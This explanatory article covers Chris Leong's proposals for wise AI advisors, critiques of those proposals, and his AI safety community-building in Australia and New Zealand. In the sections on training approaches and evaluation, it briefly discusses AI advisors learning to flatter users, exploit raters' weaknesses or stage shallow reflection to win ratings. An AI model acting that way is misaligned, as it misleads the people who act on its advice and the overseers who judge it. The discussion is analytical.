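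If capabilities inevitably spread, wisdom technology should spread too, so Leong needs it to be less dangerous in the wrong hands. He first suggests that work on wisdom would do less to advance general capabilities, because a wise AI might not need an especially powerful base model (the general-purpose model that developers start from). After all, the wisest people you know don't all have exceptional brainpower. The analogy is limited, though, because those people all have human brains, with a great deal of common sense that a weak model may lack. Leong also admits that o1, an OpenAI model that does better when it spends longer reasoning, makes it less likely that a wisdom explosion could happen at a lower capability level than an intelligence explosion.

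Leong gives even less support for his claim that reckless and malicious actors are less likely to pursue wisdom. He says they value it less, especially if they have to give up capabilities to get it. But good advice also helps people make money and defeat their rivals. A LessWrong commenter who liked the idea of wise advisors expected the leading labs to train for something similar by default, because such advisors help with everything, including highly lucrative work. If the commenter is right, we may get wise advisors soon, but we have one less reason to think they would mainly benefit responsible people.

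He argues more convincingly that the reckless would do badly if they tried. In a system of people and AIs, the people's judgement matters, so foolish operators would take longer to start the process or would need a more capable model. They might also ask the wrong questions or ignore the answers. Leong accepts that this protection weakens once an AI can tell its users what to ask. He adds that a reckless group that acquired a wise AI might see its own foolishness and delete the model, hand it over or reform, but he gives no example of anyone doing anything similar. He also assumes that responsibility and wisdom go together, which he says is a simplification. The simplification matters here because it leaves out patient, shrewd people with bad aims, who would presumably benefit a lot from excellent advice.

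Leong also hopes that responsible people could use wise AI to win over irresponsible ones without manipulating them. He expected ordinary AI to become superhuman at persuasion soon, but his intuition was that it would be poorly suited to honest persuasion. He reasons that honest persuasion, like wisdom, requires difficult subjective judgements, so he expects most methods of training wisdom to work for it too. But if ordinary AI does become that persuasive, responsible people who use only fair methods will face very effective competition from people who don't.

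### Four ways to train an advisor

In *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong compares four methods and calls his assessments of them "hot-takes". With imitation, developers choose several people they consider wise and train a separate model to answer as each of them would. In the direct approach, people demonstrate wise advice and rate the AI's attempts, and the AI learns to give advice that gets high ratings. In the principled approach, researchers work out what wisdom is and build an AI that advises accordingly. In the scattergun approach, the AI picks sayings and anecdotes from a fixed collection, using past users' ratings to guess which will help.

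| Approach | Power | Feasibility | Risk of the AI optimising against its users | Generalisation to new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Depends on who agrees to take part | Basic methods exist, but enough accuracy and good data may be hard to get | Lower, though not zero | Likely very good |
| Direct | Very high | Very high, as this is the standard way to train AI | Severe | Debatable |
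| Principled | High if researchers fully understand wisdom, much lower if they partly do | Low, as they would probably never finish | Much lower than direct, but still worrying if people rate the results | Potentially the best, but a partial theory would have huge blind spots |
| Scattergun | Weak | Very high | Limited, because the AI can't write its own text | Rather poor |

The fourth column gives the main reason Leong is wary of the direct approach. An AI that learns from ratings can score well by giving wise advice or advice that only seems wise. These are hard to tell apart because people disagree about what wisdom is, and it may take years to find out whether advice was good. People also tend to reveal what they already think when they ask for advice, so the AI can learn to flatter them. Leong worries that training the AI harder on such ratings will make it more likely to learn to exploit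 the raters' weaknesses.

Leong thinks imitation has a safer target because, if the AI fools us, we wrongly believe that some person X would say Y, which is less likely to do harm than wrongly believing that Y is true. We can also check with X or, if X is dead, test the model on some of X's writings that we kept out of its training. Living people can also help by answering the questions the model is least sure of, reconsidering views that seem to conflict and spelling out reasoning they would normally skip.

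The first of these advantages is smaller than it looks. If we consult a model of X because we think X is wise, we will often go straight from "X would say Y" to "we should do Y", and then a convincing fake does much the same damage. Being able to ask X helps us check that the imitation is accurate, but we still have to find out whether X is right.

Another reason Leong prefers imitation is that it keeps each person's outlook intact. Warren Buffett might give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual development, but a mixture of their advice could be worse than either's alone. The direct approach tends to produce such mixtures because it relies on many raters. With imitation, the simulated advisors can discuss how their principles apply to a new problem, and users who see them disagree are less likely to trust any one of them too much. Leong is most optimistic about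 self-organising swarms of advisors.

Leong expects imitation to generalise well because choosing a person to imitate also means choosing how that person reasons about unfamiliar situations. The person would reason that way, but a model could copy the style of their old answers without the reasoning, and it has the fewest examples to learn from in unfamiliar situations. Imitation also limits the wisdom explosion, because copies of wise people won't be wiser than the originals unless they gain something from debating each other or having more information. Leong lists several techniques for achieving this but gives no results.

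Leong answers the objection that choosing whom to imitate is subjective by saying that choosing raters is subjective too. Imitation makes the choice visible, and different groups can choose different people. As a fallback, the imitations could help researchers with the other approaches, for instance by writing training data. In May 2025 he still found imitation especially promising, but he no longer wanted to rely on it alone and had become interested in wise advisors more broadly.

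### Objections to aiming for wisdom

*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* also won a prize in the competition. The organisers had described wisdom as thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. The post argues that this is too close to plain good reasoning, and defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics by intuition. The Go-playing program AlphaGo has a network that almost instantly suggests promising moves and a search that slowly works through what might follow. Wisdom in this sense resembles the network, which can suggest a move but not explain it.

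The author therefore wants early advanced AIs to be "smart but not wise". They think we should build a Peter Singer AI, which works out the implications of common moral intuitions in steps we can check, before a Dalai Lama AI, whose insights we would have to take on faith. In February 2025 Leong replied that his position was "the exact opposite" and that he would explain it in a forthcoming sequence of posts. He then linked to his existing notes for the meantime.

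Those notes contain only part of an answer to the objection. If you doubt an imitation, you can ask the person it imitates, but that doesn't show you why a wise person's intuition is correct. The objection also depends heavily on its definition of wisdom. Much of what Leong wants from wise advisors, such as spotting bad assumptions and planning well, doesn't have to be intuitive.

The LessWrong commenter who expected labs to train for wisdom objected for a different reason. They thought focusing on wisdom avoids the hard part of alignment, the problem of getting AIs to pursue the goals we intend. They saw work on wisdom as a useful supplement to alignment research but not a substitute, and thought this work would be easier than Leong expected. They said AI research tools had already made them wiser by giving them a broader context for decisions, mostly through good prompting. But they feared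 flattering AIs that confidently support people's bad ideas about alignment, so they preferred AI that helps people become wiser to AI whose superior wisdom we would have to trust.

Leong agreed that advisors working with humans were more promising, at least at first, than wise agents acting alone, and said he hadn't decided how best to use wisdom technology. This leaves most of the objection unanswered. An advisor that can't act by itself can do less direct damage, but it still has to be honest, because people will act on what it tells them.

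In June 2025 the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni asked which kind of wisdom people have in mind when they want AIs to become wiser. He worried that competition could make philosophical views spread for reasons other than their merit, and that early accidents could determine whose views AIs end up deferring to. This is a difficulty for imitation, because somebody has to choose the people to imitate. Leong's essay deliberately left the definition of wisdom broad. His list of possible projects, published the same month, included working out which types of wisdom deserve priority, but he had not answered that question himself.

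### Wise machines and metacognition

A few days after Leong posted his wisdom explosion essay on LessWrong, a group of psychologists, computer scientists and others published a more developed account of wisdom in machines. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi et al., 2024) defines wisdom as the ability to navigate intractable problems, meaning those that analytic techniques such as optimisation can't handle. A problem might be intractable because it involves values we can't put on one scale, outcomes we can't list, or a choice that changes what we want. It might also be chaotic, keep changing, lie far outside our experience or take too much computing power to solve.

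People deal with such problems partly through rules of thumb and stories about what might happen. These often conflict, as "trust your judgement" does with "trust the experts". So Johnson and colleagues emphasise metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. People use it to get the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies and check that the result makes sense. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms and consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She considers whether the colleague's knowledge fits this case, then accepts the colleague's view. Leong liked the account but thought "intractable" was a strong word for a problem that the cardiologist solved by putting her ego aside.

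The article argues that AI research has neglected metacognition. Language models may invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and may misjudge their own abilities or the strength of their evidence. Better metacognition should make AIs more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer. The article is an opinion piece that argues mostly by analogy with humans and reports no experiment of its own.

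Their account also raises a problem for imitation. AI training usually targets outputs rather than reasoning, so an AI could copy a wise person's decisions without being wise itself. They suggest first training a model to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, then training it to carry the strategy out. Alternatively, developers could ask for both the strategy and the answer, and reward the model only if both are right. Leong's plan to collect people's unspoken reasoning partly addresses this problem, since the model could then copy more than their conclusions.

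Johnson and colleagues would test AIs for wisdom by adapting tasks that psychologists already use with people. A participant reads about a social dilemma, or a choice between things that are hard to compare, and reflects on what to do next. Raters then score the reflection against criteria fixed in advance. For AIs, the cases would have to be new, so that the model can't rely on memorised answers, and detailed enough to resemble real life. Some should involve decisions that an AI might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Other models could do the rating if their scores agreed with those of humans. Leong worried that an AI could learn to satisfy the raters with a shallow show of reflection, the same problem he sees in the direct approach. Johnson and colleagues don't think tests are enough either, and recommend introducing wise AIs slowly so that people can judge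 them by their behaviour.

He also worried that wise people sometimes know what to do without being able to explain it, which would make it hard to judge wisdom by reasoning. Igor Grossmann, a co-author of the article, replied in private correspondence that he had evidence from many countries that most cultures see wise decisions as mainly deliberate. That weakens the prize-winning objection's definition of wisdom as intuition, but an AI's reasoning would still need to be checked. The journal version of the article cites research suggesting that models' stated reasoning often doesn't match what produced their answers, so a Peter Singer AI might be harder to check than it looks.

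Leong disagrees most sharply with Johnson and colleagues about values. They suggest that aligning AIs with good ways of reasoning may work better than aligning them with the "right" values, since people disagree about values and today's may be wrong. They add that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and that wise AIs might too. Leong doubted this because he accepts the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and saw no reason why wisdom should be different. He also expected people to disagree about good reasoning, though perhaps less than about values. The article gives his doubts some support by noting that most theories treat concern for others as a part of wisdom in addition to metacognition, so improving an AI's metacognition might not make it care more about others. But his view also counts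 against his own hope that wise AI would make reckless people more responsible, since it could instead make them better at pursuing their existing goals.

Leong summarised the article and commented on it, but he didn't write it. Johnson and colleagues' preprint of November 2024, their revision of May 2025 and the version they published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 all list the same eleven authors, and he isn't among them. The journal version's acknowledgements name only funders. In *Linkpost to a Summary of "Imagining and building wise machines"*, he refers to "my summary" and says that he added commentary and a glossary and made changes after feedback from one of the authors. None of this suggests that he contributed to the article itself.

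Leong wrote the summary partly because the paper's idea of a "virtuous cycle" resembled his wisdom explosion. In the paper's narrower version, robustness, explainability, cooperation and safety each make some of the others easier to achieve. The paper doesn't describe a system that repeatedly uses its wisdom to become wiser. Leong also thought the authors mainly imagined wise AIs acting directly in the world, whereas he wanted people to make up for the AI's weaknesses. Grossmann told Leong he liked the idea of wise advisors and that the article didn't argue against it. The journal version even says that AI will remain a tool for people in the medium term, although it begins by noting that AIs increasingly act as agents.

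### From a research project to a weekly series

In 2025 Leong led a project on wise AI advisors at AI Safety Camp, where small teams do AI safety research. His team included Chris Cooper, Matt Hampton and Richard Kroon. At the end of May he launched a weekly series called Wise AI Wednesdays. He meant it to share the team's work first and related research later, and to help make wise AI a subfield of AI safety.

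He had expected to struggle to convince funders, but they were more interested in neighbouring topics than he had thought, so by then he had begun to put more effort into building the field. He feared that little of the new activity would help prevent catastrophes, and that it would be harder to redirect once researchers had settled into an orthodoxy. He also wanted people to work on theory and practice at the same time, because those who only theorise can easily miss a practical problem that makes the whole idea unworkable. He thought critics of a new field should at first focus on what to prioritise, and look for fatal flaws once there were reasonable proposals to examine.

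In his prize essays, Leong promised a longer LessWrong sequence on training wise advisors by imitation. It would include the full argument against pursuing intelligence, a discussion of which kinds of wisdom are valuable, and a post on whether a wisdom explosion is a coherent idea. GreaterWrong's copy of *Wise AI Wednesdays* lists seven posts, some older than the series. None of them has a promised title, and neither does any LessWrong post listed under Chris_Leong up to July 2025. The series includes the original wisdom explosion essay, which Leong had presented as a preview of the fuller argument.

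## AI safety groups and fellowships in Australia and New Zealand

Leong had been organising people around AI safety for several years before he tried to build a field around wise AI. In December 2021 he announced a summer fellowship in Sydney. He also co-founded AI Safety Australia and New Zealand with Yanni Kyriacos. The group's Alignment Forum page invites people who want to get more involved to call Leong.

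In *Year 2 Funding Proposal*, written around March 2025, Kyriacos says that he and Leong ran the group part-time from 2022 to April 2024, normally for less than ten hours a week between them. In May 2024 Kyriacos went full-time on a one-year grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI and other long-term risks. He writes that Leong "moved on to other interests".

Leong's own posts mostly support this. In *What I'm Doing* (2022), he described running monthly events in Sydney and online events every few weeks, and said he was still experimenting to get a reliable turnout. He hoped eventually to hand the work over to someone who might suit it better, so the change in 2024 was roughly what he had wanted. He spent much of 2025 on wise AI, which was also his project at ERA, whose *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists him among its researchers. But by December he was organising again,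 recruiting for another Sydney fellowship, and his EA Forum profile still described him as doing local movement-building.

While working part-time, the founders tried more than fifteen kinds of event, taught introductory courses, ran retreats and two advocacy campaigns, and started groups in Brisbane and Melbourne. In about his first ten months full-time, Kyriacos grew the newsletter from 118 to 454 subscribers, ran meetups in six cities for over 350 people, opened a coworking space in Sydney and held a careers conference for more than 55 people. He argued that this showed how much a full-time leader adds, and asked for $121,070 to avoid going back to relying only on volunteers.

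His case is plausible, but the Facebook figures complicate it. He gives 294 members for the part-time phase, which he dates in one place to 2021–2023, and 478 at the start of May 2024. If the first figure is from the end of 2023, the group gained 184 members in the four months before he went full-time and just over 220 in the next eleven. The proposal also mostly reports attendance, satisfaction and estimated connections between people, which are weak evidence of how many went on to do useful work. The group was still active in early 2026, when it co-hosted a careers event with a talk by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

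Leong announced the Melbourne group on 9 June 2022. AI Safety Melbourne welcomes people who have never heard of AI safety, and its events range from dinners and hackathons to writing submissions to government. A month after the announcement, however, Leong wrote that he mostly brought in people he knew and effective altruists who already cared about AI, because he thought helping engaged people into careers mattered more than increasing their number.

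That November, in *AI Safety Microgrant Round*, Leong, Morenikeji and Kristoffersson (2022) offered $6,000 of their own money in grants of up to $2,000. They favoured field-building because technical research is harder to judge, and they wanted each grant to make a visible difference, such as starting a new local group. One of them had earlier paid $200 towards ten maths lessons for someone, who used the results to win a larger grant. They named no recipients in the discussion, so it is hard to say what the round achieved. In June 2023, Leong said the round had been a one-off and that other organisations had since run their own.

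### The first Sydney fellowship

The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship ran for seven weeks from 10 January 2022. The original plan was for three people to put in $2,000 each, enough for desks in a coworking space, weekly lunches and some social events. Leong accepted all five applicants.

Leong had asked applicants to propose a project, but only one fellow did research. Two had just finished honours degrees and were about to start PhDs, and two more wanted to change careers. Leong decided they would gain more from working out their next step than from a research project. He had most wanted two people to study what AI safety in Australia and New Zealand needed, and then organise it. Some applicants listed this, but mostly because he had named it as his top priority.

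In his review that March, Leong described several problems. He had the idea late and had to work around the fixed dates of the university summer break. He was also slow to follow up with the Long-Term Future Fund, so his early advertisements were vague about how much money fellows would get. He often messaged his advisers, waited about six hours and then decided alone. He was still uncomfortable about this afterwards.

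The Omicron wave of Covid peaked in Australia just as the fellowship began, and Leong spent the first few weeks in isolation. He had hesitated to take on a co-organiser for such a small programme, but had brought in James Dao, who kept it going. New Zealanders faced quarantine when they returned home, and only one applied. Leong had also offered free desks to AI professionals willing to share their knowledge, but nobody applied, and the friend he persuaded to take one mostly stayed home to avoid the virus.

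Leong thought most of the benefit went to two fellows who had been interested in AI safety but had done little about it. They spoke to careers organisations and applied for funding, and he gave the more experienced fellows much of the credit for getting them involved. This is largely his impression, because he sent out his survey a few weeks after the fellowship ended and got few replies.

### The online round and the 2026 design

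The second round took place online. On its 2026 website, the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship calls that round "subjectively much less effective than the first", but adds that several participants now work in AI safety. It doesn't say how long the round lasted or how many people took part.

Leong organised the third round with Jack Payne in Sydney, and Michael Kerrison was to run a Melbourne cohort if enough good candidates applied. The design differs from the first in several ways:

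| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Seven weeks in person | Seven weeks in person, then three of remote support |
| Attendance | Usually four days a week | Saturdays, plus an optional weekday |
| Money for fellows | Up to $1,000 each for two from outside Sydney | No stipends or accommodation; flights for some top candidates |
| Work | A project in theory, career planning in practice | A project for everyone, with 5–10 hours a week for it |
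| Knowledge expected | None specified | Basic machine learning and core AI safety ideas, with some exceptions |

Some of these changes address problems from 2022. Fewer compulsory days make it easier for people with jobs to attend, and the remote weeks give fellows time to finish. The organisers also promised mentors, whereas in 2022 Leong had steered applicants away from research because he didn't know which mentors he could find. He kept the format of a short talk followed by questions because he thinks people often schedule talks that nobody especially wants to hear.

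The timing changed less. He had hoped to start organising much earlier next time, but he posted his forum announcements on 2 December 2021 and 4 December 2025, each for a January start. The second mentions a deadline that Sunday, so he may have already been advertising elsewhere.

The organisers say that other programmes are designed mainly to speed up careers. They promise instead to do their best to equip fellows "to make a difference", and treat help with getting into the field as secondary. Someone can get a job in AI safety without having thought much about whether it will help, so the fellows spend a lot of time discussing how to reason about advanced AI and where they can best contribute. Leong had made a related argument in April 2025, that most summer fellowships look for people who are immediately useful and at least one should give very talented people freedom to explore. But because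 the programme is part-time and pays no stipends, it can only give that freedom to people who can support themselves.

The promise is also hard to check, and the organisers too cite earlier fellows' careers instead. Of the five fellows from 2022, three work in AI safety. Another co-founded an organisation working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), which still exists, though he now does other things. The organisers caution that this is "certainly not counterfactual impact", meaning that it doesn't show how many would have ended up in the same place anyway. Leong's review gives a reason for this caution, as he thought a fellowship advertised at the last minute, with uncertain money and mentors, would attract only people who were already serious. The website predates the 2026 round, so it has no results from that round.

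### Reaching people and letting them in

The first fellowship also shaped Leong's thinking about how to build a community. *Community Building* (Leong, 2022) contrasts a "micro" approach, which adapts a programme to individuals, with a "macro" approach, which sets standard rules. An organiser taking the micro approach might move lunch so that one participant can get to a lecture, or pay for someone's plane ticket. Requiring everyone to attend six out of eight sessions would be an example of the macro approach.

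Leong thinks new groups should lean towards micro methods because these help them reach a critical mass. He believed the fellowship needed at least four people. With fewer, they would learn little from each other, and the programme might look like such a failure that nobody would apply the next year. So he started with firm expectations and relaxed them as he struggled to recruit. He expects organisers to standardise more as a community grows, since personal exceptions take time and start to look unfair. The 2026 round combined the two approaches, with compulsory Saturdays but discussions tailored to the group. The drawback of micro methods is that success with five people is weak evidence of how the programme would do with fifty, when organisers would not have time to make individual arrangements.

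In *The Bar for Contributing to AI Safety is Lower than You Think* (2024), he argued that people can help without doing groundbreaking research. The field had grown faster than its supply of mentors, so people who listened well and gave good feedback were in demand. Humility and a willingness to keep learning can partly make up for less raw intelligence, and someone who keeps reading and commenting may eventually find an idea of their own to pursue.

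One commenter, Mjreard, replied that the bar for contributing is low but the bar for being paid to contribute is high. Leong's post doesn't make this distinction, which matters a lot to someone planning a career. Others, including Kyriacos, objected to Leong's remark that below some level of intelligence it is hard to be a net contributor. Kyriacos said most readers were smarter than he was, yet he seemed to be having a positive impact. Leong answered that Kyriacos was smarter than he made out and an excellent marketer. Leong added that he didn't want to be dishonest about intelligence to please people. Under the LessWrong version of the post, a commenter cited a survey in which effective altruists and alignment researchers greatly overestimated how much their peers value high intelligence. This supports Leong's claim that people misjudge the bar, but doesn't show where the bar is.

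His practice fits Mjreard's distinction quite well. The Melbourne group is open to anyone, while the 2026 fellowship was aimed at "immensely talented" people, who were expected to know what gradient descent is (the standard method for adjusting a model during training). The fellowship's website still urges people who are unsure to apply.

### How much time is left

Recruiting takes time to pay off. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, imagined a new local group that takes two years to develop good programmes and two more to scale up, then runs for five. Its members need five years to become capable researchers and spend another five doing research. For a group that began when he wrote, those nineteen years would end in 2041. He concluded that even if the critical period for research was still to come, the critical period for recruiting might already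 have arrived. He announced the Melbourne group the next day.

The group's full benefit takes nineteen years to arrive, but the first benefits come much sooner. On the same assumptions, someone who joins at the start is a capable researcher after five years. Another commenter thought many leading researchers had needed only about a year. Three of Leong's first five fellows were working in AI safety within four years, though not necessarily doing important research.

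Thomas Woodside argued that if advanced AI was five years away, recruiting undergraduates wouldn't matter at all, so on short timelines the crunch had already passed. Leong accepted that this was plausible and said he was mainly addressing people who expected AI to take longer. Abby Hoskin asked whether short timelines meant that organisers should move into alignment research themselves. Leong replied that he wasn't confident enough that timelines were short, and that humanity's best chances of survival might lie in scenarios where AI takes longer. This is a reasonable bet, but it means the case for recruiting depends on AI taking longer than he feared.

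By October 2025 Leong was less hopeful about growth. In *How the AI Safety Community Can Counter Safety Washing* (2025), an unfinished outline with some draft text, he tried to explain why AI safety had lost the political ground it gained after ChatGPT. "Safety washing" means making a show of safety without doing much about the serious risks. His main example was the Paris AI summit of February 2025, whose statement gave safety one paragraph and presented it as a way to secure AI's economic benefits. He thought politicians, AI companies, open-source developers and others find the risks inconvenient, so they persuade themselves that the risks are overblown.

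He thought that two ordinary political strategies, building a large coalition and winning small concessions, would probably achieve too little before AI became dangerous. He therefore wanted the AI safety community to prepare mainly for an AI disaster that makes politicians willing to take strong action, and secondarily for mass unemployment. Such an opening might be short, so people would need to have plans and organisations ready. But a disaster may get people's attention without producing the right policy. As he wrote in his own notes, even Covid didn't lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

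A commenter liked the idea of preparing but didn't share Leong's confidence that timelines were short. They were also surprised that he had said so little about the AI safety community's conflicts of interest, since many of its members work for AI companies or have money in them. Leong replied that he wished he had more strategic clarity, but didn't address the conflicts of interest.

The outline is in some tension with the fellowship he advertised less than two months later, because he had written that movement growth was probably too slow. He still wanted some people to work on growth, and fellows who understand strategy could help prepare for a crisis. But the programme would have to train them before the crisis arrived.

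### Start-ups and the dispute over Mechanize

Leong also wanted people to found organisations. *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship v1.0* (Leong, 2025) lists incubators, investors and sources of support, and he kept a wiki version up to date until at least September. The directory contains almost no argument, though Leong warned that one programme for "defensive" technology might produce autonomous weapons or medical software that did nothing to reduce existential risk.

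He had been much more forceful about Mechanize, a start-up he opposed. Three people from the forecasting group Epoch AI founded it in April 2025 to supply training data that helps AI replace human workers. In *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, a thread he began in 2019, Leong said organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. He argued that forecasters benefit from colleagues who disagree about risk and from outsiders who share information freely, but that both depend on trust that staff won't use what they learn to speed up AI. He said employers also have to consider what a job empowers someone to do after they leave.

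This complicates Leong's claim that the bar is low. A field that admits people readily will admit some who later work against its aims, and screening for agreement reduces the diversity he values. His answer was that responsible, honest people deserve support even when their views are the opposite of yours. That seems right, but an employer can learn what candidates believe much more easily than it can predict how they will behave when offered a lot of money.

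At the end of May, after Mechanize turned to automating software engineering, Leong called it "even more irresponsible than we previously thought". Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, replied that he thought a software singularity, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, was unlikely. Even if one was likely, he said, faster AI would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing enough long-term harm to outweigh them.

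Leong asked whether a singularity was unlikely enough to "bet the house on it", and why anyone would speed up a technology that was already moving so fast. He said that if Barnett feared stagnation, he could wait to see whether progress stalled, and that the main reason not to wait was to cash in on the AI boom. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, called this a clear strawman, because Barnett had given other reasons. Greenblatt had some sympathy, though, with the view that Mechanize was an implausible choice on altruistic grounds, even for someone who shared its founders' beliefs. Leong answered that money can distort people's judgement without their noticing. He said he couldn't know whether that had happened here, but found it suspicious.

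Greenblatt was right about the strawman. Leong asked a good question about the odds, but Barnett had said he would favour acceleration even if a singularity was likely. Their disagreement was over whether speeding up AI makes lasting harm more likely, and Leong gave no argument on that point in the exchange. He asked readers not to vote Barnett's comment below zero, because he thought it deserved a hearing.

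In February 2026 Leong proposed setting up a competitor to Epoch that people could trust with sensitive findings about AI's progress. JoshYou, writing as a member of Epoch, welcomed the idea of competitors and named seven organisations and projects whose work already overlapped with Epoch's. Another commenter asked what mistakes Epoch had made apart from Mechanize. Leong said he had found some of its analysis weak and had commented at the time, but didn't have time to look for the comments.
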